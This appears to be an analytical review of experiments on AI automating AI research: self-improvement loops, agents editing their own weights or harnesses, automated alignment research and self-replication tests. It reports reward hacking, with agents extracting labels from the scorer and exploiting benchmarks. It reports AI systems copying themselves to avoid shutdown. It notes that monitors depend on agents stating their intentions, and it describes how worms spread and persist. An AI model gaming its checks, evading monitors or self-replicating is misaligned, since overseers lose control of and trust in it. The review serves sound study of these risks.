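| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of GPU hours and fixed almost every technical problem without help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

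**Forming and testing hypotheses.** The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and both graders said the ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested them on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them after weak results. The agent working on the detector rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left, and then argued that no detector of the required kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". The agent working on personality traits had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but it settled on the first method after five hours.

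**Using feedback.** The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One difficulty was that the reviews listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The agents also relied on the one outside reviewing tool that was lenient.

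**Starting over.** Both agents reran experiments and added checks, but neither abandoned its approach after the first ten hours or so. They could start a copy of themselves with no memory of the failed attempts, but rarely did. David Africa, the other grader, noticed that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

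To check whether the harness had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. This agent did better at finding a realistic dataset. But it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on small tests of different ideas, and had little left to develop the most promising one. Most of the other failures recurred.

In trial runs without extra reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers. Even with extra reasoning, the agent committed too early and failed to start over. This is small but direct evidence that more reasoning can improve much of a research project without fixing the judgement.

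Two questions are a very small sample, and top conferences also reject most papers written by people. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The co-authors disagree about whether the failures reflect poor judgement, a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of a first idea.

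*Into the Unknown* (2026) is a broader test, with nine agents and 15 open research problems. All 135 submissions failed the requirements specific to their problem. In 83 of them the agent missed the targets a scientist had set, and in 104 the analysis or explanation was inadequate. Under more lenient grading, GPT-6 Astra came close on four of the 15 problems and Claude Opus 5.5 on three, while five of the nine agents came close on none.

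In *Into the Unknown*, 85 submissions reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, while the final papers in the NeurIPS study contained no misrepresented results. One possible reason for the difference is that Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five false or invented results that way.

In all of these projects, people supplied the research question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chooses its own question within a broad area and writes a finished paper on it. AI reviewers rated the agent's five papers as at or nearly at the standard for a workshop but below that for a main conference track, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality.

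### Whether judgement is the bottleneck

Some people think that AI research is limited mainly by a shortage of judgement, and that better reasoning does little to supply it. Salvaggio cites the NeurIPS study as evidence for this, and adds that self-improvement needs a variety of ideas, which copies of one model can't easily provide. Kanke's experiment gives some support to the point about variety. On one of the seven papers, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same check of the same argument, even though the models came from two companies.

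Two assessments of the newest models also support this view, but only indirectly, because neither is about choosing research questions. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence but "very low wisdom", mainly because it often fails to work out what its user wants. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

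On this view, scores on tests of judgement should stay roughly flat while scores in mathematics and programming keep rising. Each additional agent should contribute less, because agents pursue similar ideas. People would still set the direction of research, and its pace would level off at the limit of what they can direct.

Anthropic takes the opposing view. It thinks most progress comes from scaling up and fixing what breaks, so it expects acceleration even if Claude never develops good research judgement, because each researcher can steer far more work. It also thinks judgement may arrive later than other skills. On this view, research speeds up while people still choose the questions, and each generation of models then takes over more of the choices. Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They cite the idea-prediction and next-step results as signs of progress, but say there is no good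 data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow research down.

Models seem able to acquire some research judgement. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from near chance to 77 percent once it had a record of which ideas had worked, and AI companies have large private records of their own experiments. But training on such records requires measurable outcomes, as training on verifiable tasks does. It should therefore work better for predicting whether a filter saves compute than for predicting whether a new line of research will matter in three years. Consistent with this, models have so far improved most clearly on questions that can be answered from outcomes or hindsight.

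Whether fast experiments can replace good choices depends on how much staff time and compute each experiment takes. Suppose one idea in 20 works, and a researcher with good judgement can pick out a group in which one in 5 works. Without that judgement, each success takes an average of 20 experiments instead of 5. If agents cut the staff time per experiment to a tenth, the 20 experiments take less staff time than the 5 used to, which helps a company short of researchers. But the 20 experiments still use four times as much compute. That is practical when each test takes a few minutes on one chip, as in much of the work on making programs faster. It is much less practical when an idea's benefits appear only in a large training run, where good judgement would save the most compute.

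## Experiments in which an AI system improves an AI system

Several companies and research groups have had AI systems work on improving AI with little human help along the way. These experiments come closer to recursive self-improvement than tests of a single ability do, because each produces a changed AI system, or a method for making one, that could be used in the next round.

Nearly all of these experiments use the same loop. A language model proposes a change, such as new code or a different training method. A program runs the changed system, and a scorer measures how well it does. The loop keeps the change if the score is good enough and otherwise discards it. Then the model proposes another change, usually using the earlier scores as input.

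A loop that keeps the highest-scoring changes also keeps some that scored well by luck. Suppose fifty changes are all useless, but chance makes each score vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of the fifty will look about 4.5 points better than the original. Careful experiments therefore use one set of tasks to guide the model, a second set, hidden from the model, to decide which changes to keep, and a third set, which plays no part in the search, to estimate the gain without this bias.

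### Savings in Google's computing

AlphaEvolve has the clearest practical results. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), its user describes the problem, writes a simple program that solves it, and typically also supplies the evaluator. Gemini models then modify some of the better programs found so far.

People set both the goal and the standard of success, which can be slow work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes mathematical projects in which experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

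Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and a follow-up a year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), report these results inside Google:

| Where Google used it | Result |
|---|---|
| Scheduling work in data centres | Recovers 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide compute on average |
| A matrix multiplication used in Gemini | 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent |
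| FlashAttention, a standard calculation in language models | Up to 32.5 percent faster |
| Deciding what to keep in fast memory | Two days of work instead of months |

AlphaEvolve's scheduling gain is solid evidence because Google measured it over more than a year of normal operation. AlphaEvolve writes a separate program for each problem, so it matters less whether a gain carries over to new tasks.

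The second row describes a feedback loop, since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and sped up Gemini's training. On the published figures, this loop is weak. AlphaEvolve made one calculation 23 percent faster, but that cut training time by only 1 percent, so the calculation must have taken up only about 5 percent of that time. Effective compute has been growing roughly tenfold a year, and at that rate a 1 percent saving equals about a day and a half of ordinary progress. Many such savings could add up, though, and by 2026 Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly to design its next AI chips.

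### Agents that rewrite their own harness

The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests each rewrite on programming benchmarks instead.

The experiment starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A fixed procedure analyses the agent's past attempts and suggests a new feature, and the agent writes that feature into a copy of its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

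After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, the best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench tasks used to test it, up from 20 percent. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files. They had also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Some of the gain may therefore come from spending more on each task.

On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, a smaller gain.

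The improvements also carried over to a different model and to different benchmarks. When both harnesses ran on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best one solved 59.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the original solved 19 percent. An agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. An agent developed on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 percent compared with the starting agent's 20 percent.

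Weco AI, which builds research agents, ran a more tightly controlled experiment. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system of two agents. The inner agent improves programs on AI research tasks that Weco chose, and the outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code. The inner agent has a fixed budget in dollars for each task, so a rewrite can't raise its score just by making it spend more. The grade that decides whether to keep a rewrite comes from data the inner agent never sees.

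In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites. Weco then tested the final agent on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's own agent |
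|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Data-science competitions (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Research codebases (FML-Bench) | 15.0 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four. Its lead over Weco's own agent is clear on the programming contests but within the margin of error on the research codebases. The large gap in the weather result comes from only three runs on a single task. The final agent found a similar good solution in every run, while the starting agent and Weco's own agent each found a comparable one at most once.

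Much of the improvement was ordinary engineering. The starting agent put its entire history into every request to the model. The final agent sends a short summary instead, which made typical requests between 7 and 50 times shorter and allows more attempts on the same budget. The final agent also switches between five strategies instead of always refining its best solution so far. Some of the other code it accumulated does nothing useful. For example, one added rule for picking the final answer never changed the agent's choice.

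### A model that edits its own weights

In ordinary training, an optimization program calculates the changes to a model's weights. In 2026 several groups tried having a model write the changes itself.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) asked four versions of the open model Qwen3.5, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights, to edit their own weights. Each model received its graded answers to mathematics problems, could read and change its weights with Python code, and could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit. The researchers chose the goal and the problems and blocked all ordinary training.

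Only the largest model improved, and its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Part of the gain came from finishing more answers within the length limit. On one problem, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering, while the edited model solved it. In the eight sessions of the main test, the model withdrew its edit five times and submitted it three times, and two of the submitted edits brought a statistically significant gain.

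The smaller models failed in different ways. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit. The 4-billion version made edits that left it unable to solve any of its test problems, then withdrew those edits. The 9-billion version submitted its edit anyway, and its score fell from 47.5 percent to zero.

An even smaller model did improve when an outside program chose which edits to keep. In *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a version of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion weights proposed thousands of edits, most of which were invalid or useless. At best, accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems rose from 11.8 to 62.2 percent. But the model seems to have had little basis for choosing its edits. When the weights were listed in order, 62 percent of its edits went to the first layer. Its explanation for one successful edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from a practice problem.

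Ling and colleagues also replaced the model with a program that made random edits. In a version of the experiment with weaker results overall, the best random search reached 32.8 percent on GSM8K and the best self-editing run reached 31.9 percent. On a harder set of problems, the model's own edits beat random ones at the same budget. So a loop can improve a model even when the edits reflect little understanding of it, provided that the scorer is good and the loop makes enough attempts. The 27-billion-parameter model is more interesting because it diagnosed a fault and used its tests to decide whether to keep its edit.

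### AI agents as alignment researchers

In Anthropic's experiments, agents looked for better ways to train other models. In the first, they worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's unreliable labels. This is a small-scale version of people supervising an AI more capable than they are.

The score is the share of the "performance gap" that a method recovers. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the strong model would be right 80 percent of the time if trained on correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 70 percent recovers half of the gap and scores 0.5.

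Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two people spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time in total and costing about $18,000. The agents trained small models to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

The comparison favours the agents somewhat. They started with the people's code and put in several times as many hours. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test, so 0.97 is probably too high. But fitting to the test can't easily explain the whole rise from 0.23 to 0.97, and the best method also worked on mathematics and programming data the agents had not used. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on programming.

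The agents also made faster progress when people gave each of the nine a different, loosely described direction. When all nine chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few similar ideas. Prescribing a detailed workflow made them perform worse.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the better methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It brought a gain of half a point, which could easily be due to chance. They suspect they applied the method badly, since they tried only one way of getting the model to express a preference. But the agents had also been tuning their methods to particular models and data, so a company can't count on such gains carrying over to a large model.

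In a larger study that followed in August 2026, Anthropic had agents work on ten alignment failures, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents searched the literature, built training data, trained small open models and tested them on public benchmarks that people had chosen. They closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure.

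For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while methods from six experienced safety researchers closed 20 percent. The researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their methods after seeing a result, whereas the agents made more than 150 attempts in one run. The result is therefore stronger evidence that fast repetition helps than that the agents had better ideas. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' proposals were versions of a single published technique.

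These gains transferred better than those of the first project. The best methods worked on tests that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. A weaker model can therefore do useful work on a stronger one. Anthropic did not test whether the gains survive further extensive reinforcement learning.

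*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published by Lu and colleagues in *Nature* in March 2026, describes the AI Scientist, which gives AI a larger role in choosing the work. According to Srikanth and colleagues, the system comes up with ideas, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews the result in one pipeline. Someone would still have to use the paper's findings to build a better AI system. Because the system reviews its own work, its verdict is weaker evidence than a measured speed or an outside test. Srikanth and colleagues mention recurring faults in such systems, such as declaring success too early and drifting from the intended method.

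### Testing for recursive gain

All of these experiments improved something, but recursive gain also requires the improved system to be better than its predecessor at making the next improvement, given the same resources. Many of the experiments never used the improved system to make further improvements.

| Experiment | Gain on new tasks | Who made the next improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Held in Google's live systems | AlphaEvolve, on Gemini models that train slightly faster |
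| Darwin Gödel Machine | Mostly held | The improved agents |
| AIDE², main run | Held | Weco's own agent, throughout |
| Fan and colleagues | Held for the largest model only | The original model, in each session |
| Ling and colleagues | Held for the best runs | The edited model |
| Weak-to-strong project | Held in part, with no clear gain in production | Claude, which the project did not change |
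| Ten alignment failures | Held | Claude, which the study did not change |

Successive gains alone don't show whether models are getting better or worse at improving themselves. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, had a 27-billion-parameter model edit its own weights for five generations, with each edited model writing the next edit. Accuracy on the problems that decided which edits to keep rose by 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points. The later models may have been worse at editing, or they may have been better but had only harder improvements left to make. To tell which, Zhang and Li would have needed the original model to attempt the same later edits.

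A proper test gives each improver the same starting system, budget and scorer. In the invented example below, each improver gets $10,000 to improve an identical copy of an agent, and the numbers are average gains in points on unseen tasks.

| Improver | Recursive gain that continues | Recursive gain that fades | No recursive gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Its successor | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
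| The successor's successor | 6.3 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

The successors in the last column could still be much better than the original at their ordinary tasks. Even the result in the first column wouldn't guarantee that progress accelerates, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the systems' ability to find them.

The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some of the best evidence of recursive gain. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting, so the improved agents never rewrote anything themselves. That version improved at first but soon levelled off, while the self-modifying version kept improving and reached a higher score. The result fits the theory well, since rewriting an agent is itself a programming task. However, the comparison is by round and doesn't hold cost equal, and an agent that has learned to make several attempts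 may spend more on each rewrite.

In the later *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let the agents rewrite the procedure that suggests new features. They developed agents on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then used them to produce agents for grading mathematics. The original agents were still effective improvers on the new task, and nearly all of the benefit came from the improving part of the agent, which had learned to keep records of past results. This is good evidence that skill at improving agents can grow and carry over to a different field. However, the underlying models were fixed, and the researchers say they haven't shown self-accelerating improvement.

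Weco calls its version of the test the "ignition test". Srikanth and colleagues took the best agent from the first half of the main run and had two outer agents try to improve it further. One was the agent itself, and the other was Weco's own agent, which had produced it. Each had three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for Weco's.

The improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, while Weco's agent needed about 40. That could be a real advantage, but three runs of each agent are too few to tell. In the invented example, suppose individual runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. An 80 percent chance of detecting the one-point difference between the first two improvers would then require about 63 runs with each and cost about $1.3 million in total.

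The original AIDE² run also ended near 0.78. If harness changes can't take this model much higher on these tasks, even a much better improver would end at about the same grade and differ only in how quickly it got there. A future test would need harder tasks that leave more room to improve.

For weight editing, the evidence so far is negative. Ling and colleagues compared runs in which the edited model wrote the next edit with runs in which the original model wrote every edit. The average results were similar, which isn't surprising for a model that understood so little of what it was doing. Nobody has published the same comparison for a 27-billion-parameter model.

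A high benchmark score is also an unreliable sign that an agent is good at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between the two in coding agents, and they propose judging an agent by the scores of its descendants. This comes closer to measuring recursive gain, but it takes longer because the descendants have to be created first.

### What holds the loops back

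The weak-to-strong agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On programming data, they wrote tests and ran the code to see which solutions worked, so they no longer needed the weak teacher. Some agents found the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the total score went up. Wen and colleagues had not expected any of these tricks, and new ones appeared after they patched the old ones.

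Monitoring helps catch attempts to cheat. In the ten-failures study, a Claude model read about 1,600 records of the agents' work and found such attempts in 39 of them (2.4 percent). The monitor relied partly on the agents describing their intentions in their written reasoning, which Anthropic warns future models may not do.

Self-improvement doesn't necessarily make cheating worse. Weco asked its agents to write faster code for graphics chips and checked whether the code was also faster in a real training program. Of the 38 cases for each agent, 55 percent counted as exploiting the test for the starting agent and 32 percent for the final agent, a difference of about nine cases. Hidden grading may have favoured agents whose solutions really worked. The final agent also repaired a faulty scoring script, but an agent with that ability may also be able to weaken its scorer.

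Later improvements were usually smaller or rarer. Zhang and Li's fifth generation brought no gain on the problems used for selection, and in Ling and colleagues' experiment, typical runs made little further progress when continued. Diminishing returns may explain this, but an experiment's set-up can also cause a plateau. The weak-to-strong score had little room left above 0.97. A harness can only use abilities its model already has, and the models in the harness experiments never changed. Newer models have since saturated SWE-bench, which suggests that a loop needs to include training better models to continue for long.

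Testing a change often takes much more compute than proposing it. In Zhang and Li's experiment, a model wrote eight edits per generation, using at most 160,000 tokens on each, or 1.28 million in total. Grading the eight edits took 16,000 answers to mathematics problems. Even if those answers averaged only 1,000 tokens, well below the limit of 16,384, grading would use more than twelve times as many tokens as writing the edits. A model that wrote edits twice as fast would therefore barely speed up this loop.

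Weco faced the same problem and ran the inner agents on a cheap model, using the more expensive one only to propose rewrites. The Darwin Gödel Machine first tested each new agent on 10 tasks and tested only the promising ones on more, but a run on SWE-bench still took about two weeks.

Testing edits on fewer questions also lets more bad changes through. When Ling and colleagues used two batches of 32 questions, more than 40 percent of the rounds that kept an edit made the model worse on separate questions. With batches four times as large, this still happened in a third of such rounds on the harder problems.

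## Experiments on self-replication

Warnings about AI often mention self-replication and self-improvement together. The Asilomar AI Principles, which thousands of researchers and industry leaders endorsed in 2017, call for strict control of systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves. Experiments since then have tested whether language models can copy themselves, but they provide only indirect evidence about whether copying helps to improve AI.

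### The Fudan study

The best-known experiment comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., 2025) reports tests of 32 systems, each combining a language model with the same simple harness. Eleven of them replicated themselves.

The study counted a copy only if it was running, separate from the original and able to do everything the original could. A valid copy could therefore copy itself again and would keep working if someone switched off the original. For this reason, Pan and colleagues used models whose weights anyone can download. An agent built on a proprietary model can copy its harness, but the copy still sends its requests to the company's server and stops working if the company turns it off.

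The researchers gave each system ten trials and told it to replicate itself, but not how. The system had to get into the target environment, move its files there, install any missing software, and start both the model and the agent program. The target was a container (an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer) on a physical server in the laboratory. A trial succeeded if the new copies of the model and agent program both responded to requests.

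Success rose with size, from 10 percent for a model with 14 billion weights to 70 percent for one with 123 billion. Every model that replicated averaged above 39 on LiveBench, a general test of ability, and reasoning was among the abilities most closely correlated with success. The rates are rough because each system had only ten trials. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. A system that replicates 10 percent of the time would fail all ten trials about a third of the time, so some of the 21 systems that never replicated may have been capable of it.

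By contrast, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 1.0 on separate parts of the task and found that the models could do only a few of them. Pan and colleagues note that even the strongest models they tested ranked well below o1 and Gemini 1.0 on many public leaderboards. The results may differ because of the tasks or because of Pan and colleagues' harness, which made the model plan three steps ahead and list what it still lacked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published too little about their harnesses for anyone to check.

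Critics of the Fudan work say, fairly, that it shows little more than an agent copying files, starting programs and reading error messages. The agents didn't have to find a computer, pay for it or keep anyone from noticing the copy. Replication under these conditions therefore takes only ordinary programming skill, which has improved enormously in AI models since early 2025. Today's best models can finish programming projects that take people a week, so it would be surprising if they couldn't do this.

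Pan and colleagues also saw successes in harder settings. Some systems copied themselves without explicit instructions after finding out that someone planned to shut them down, and some coped with missing software or too little disk space. Those results matter for safety, but for self-improvement the important part of the study is its definition of replication, which requires the copy to match the original. A perfect score therefore means two systems of the same ability.

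### Testing the parts separately

RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute, splits replication into separate abilities, including obtaining computing power, replicating onto it and keeping access to it. The institute tested seven frontier models. The models did consistently well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating the website of a company that rents it out, but struggled to install copies and keep access. One of the harder tasks required an agent to deploy copies of itself across a network and tested whether a copy could do the same.

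Testing the parts separately makes it easier to see where models fail, but the institute does not claim that a model that passes every part could complete the whole process. If replication had four stages and an agent succeeded at each 80 percent of the time, it would get through all four only 41 percent of the time, assuming it couldn't retry. Real agents often can, so multiplying the scores may underestimate their overall success rate.

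Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, criticise earlier experiments for neglecting whether a copy lasts and how an agent would pay for its computing. Their benchmark grades copying and persistence on separate scales:

| Level | Copying | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies a file within one folder | Ends with the original program |
| 1 | Starts a new process on the same machine | Continues in the background |
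| 2 | Copies itself to a neighbouring container | Restarts on a schedule |
| 3 | Moves to a remote machine | Becomes part of the system's normal start-up |
| 4 | Spreads across a network | Runs in the core of the operating system |
| 5 | Manages copies on many systems | Survives at the level of the hardware |

Eight models attempted five tasks each and passed 26 of the 40. The highest level reached was 2 on both scales, but the tasks stop at level 2, so the result doesn't show the limit of the models' abilities. The benchmark leaves out buying compute because that is hard to simulate.

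SOCK's overall score is a poor guide to ability because it rewards speed, low resource use and avoiding notice. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks and came last with 7.58, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and tied for first with 52.76. Two pairs of models also have identical scores to two decimal places, which is odd because the formula includes measured times.

It is also puzzling that GPT-5 passed only two of the five tasks, all simple jobs for a programmer, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all five. Refusals might explain some of the failures, but Raizada and colleagues do not report whether any model refused. Each container had about one gigabyte of disk space, far too little for the weights of a frontier model. The agents were copying the program that calls the model rather than the model itself, so most of these copies would fail the Fudan definition.

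In 2026, further studies showed agents copying models between deliberately vulnerable test machines. However, experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought it was too soon to panic.

### Anthropic's experiments on cheap devices

Frontier models need data-centre chips, so their developers can usually find them and switch them off. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026), Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, concluded that smaller models may be months away from being able to replicate on household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes.

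The post combines three main experiments. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese account of the work, gives the names of most of the models:

| Experiment | Who did the installing | What they installed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar hardware | Qwen3.5, with 9 billion weights | Llama 3.1, with 8 billion | Worked on 8 of 9 types |
| Eight emulated Android devices | GLM-5.2, on a separate server | A model with 8 billion weights | All 8 reached in four of five trials, 7 in the fifth |
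| Fifteen TV boxes | People | Gemma 4, with 26 billion | 0.39 tokens per second |

In the first experiment, a small model had to get another model running on hardware that ranged from a hobbyist's circuit board to a Mac and a PC with a powerful graphics card. Each device needs different software and produces different errors. An ordinary computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, follows instructions its author wrote in advance. A model can read the error message and try something else, so Zhou and Freeman think an AI worm could cope with unfamiliar devices.

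The second experiment tested all the steps together. The researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall, and started the worm on one of them. It had to find the others, copy itself to each and get a model running there. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model they tested that completed every step. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

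The TV boxes cost about $55 each and have 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold Gemma 4. The researchers therefore gave each box a few of the model's layers, and each box passed its results to the next over a local network. The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 43 minutes.

No model installed a working copy of itself in any of the three experiments. Qwen installed Llama, GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model, and people installed Gemma. GLM-5.2, which directed the spread in the second experiment, ran on a separate server because the emulated devices were too small for it. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread, whereas a copy in the Fudan study had to be able to keep running on its own.

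According to 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), no model small enough to fit on the devices can yet manage the whole process, though larger models can. A group of such devices can hold a model with at most around 30 billion weights, and a single device can hold much less. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) tested an older Gemma model with one billion weights on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. He gave the model a list of three household devices to control, and it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist.

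Zhou and Freeman expect the gap to close by the end of 2026. Small models have been gaining 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, they would gain about 3 points in the two and a half months between the post and the end of the year, enough to match GLM-5.2. Zhou and Freeman call this a rough estimate. It assumes that a small model with GLM-5.2's index score would also match it at replication, but models with similar overall scores can differ in particular skills.

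### The critics

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". His main objections were that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no login (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Kurtzer concluded that the work showed no self-replication, hacking or agency.

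The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology publication The Register. Shwartz-Ziv called the tests simplified and said they did not show self-replication. Vigliarolo described the danger as one that doesn't exist yet and accused Anthropic of stoking fear. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

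Zhou and Freeman state most of these limits themselves. They describe the four successes in five trials as an upper bound on the success rate outside the laboratory, because the emulated devices had no login. They also say where the directing model ran, and Saxton quotes their admission that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The critics are right that nobody has shown a small model spreading by itself across real household devices. The phrase "may be capable" in the post's title could lead readers to conclude more than the results support.

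The objection about instructions seems weaker. A test of ability measures what a model can do when someone wants it done, and a criminal could give the same instruction. The objection would work against a claim that models want to spread, but the post doesn't make that claim. The missing login matters more, since gaining access is much of the difficulty in practice. Other tests suggest that good models can also gain access, but combining that with the other steps would probably lower the success rate.

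### Whether copying is a component

Even if a model fully succeeded at replicating itself, the copies would add labour but not ability. If the model can't identify which of fifty research ideas deserves a month of computing, a thousand copies can't either, and they may all choose the same wrong one. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, nine copies of Claude soon converged on a few similar ideas when they chose their own directions.

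More labour can still speed up research where labour is short, so copying passes the first part of the test for a component. It may pass the third part too, since more capable models replicated more often in the Fudan study. It fails the second part, because greater skill at self-replication would hardly speed up the production of better AI. An AI company doesn't need its model to know how to copy itself, because an engineer or an existing program can start as many copies as the company's computers can run.

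Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million AI researchers. Neither this estimate nor the economists' models of an intelligence explosion depend on AI systems being able to self-replicate. In those models, the growth rate is the same whether a person or an AI system starts the extra copies.

On the Anthropic post's figures, the cheap devices would add little labour. Fifteen TV boxes together produce 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 a day. Chan and colleagues allow half a million tokens for a day of one researcher's work, which the boxes would take about 15 days to produce. Matching the 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day would take about 4.5 billion boxes.

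Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, provides a more realistic upper limit. At its peak, it included over two million devices, many of them cheap TV boxes. Two million devices could run about 133,000 groups of fifteen, which together would produce about 4.5 billion tokens a day. That is enough text for roughly 9,000 researchers by Chan and colleagues' measure.

This measure assumes models as good as expert researchers, and a model that fits on the boxes is far from that. Producing the text would also use all of the boxes' computing power, leaving none for experiments. 量子位 reports an estimate that two million devices equal only about 40 H100s, the data-centre chips that many AI companies have used for training. Forty chips are enough to post-train some small models, but companies train frontier models on many thousands, with very fast connections between them. Boxes in different homes have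 slow connections, whereas the experiment's 0.39 tokens per second came from boxes on a single local network.

A replicator could still multiply quickly. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, one group of devices would become about 133,000 groups after about 17 doublings, or seven weeks. The number of copies would grow exponentially, but every copy would run the same model, and the growth would stop when the worm ran out of vulnerable devices.

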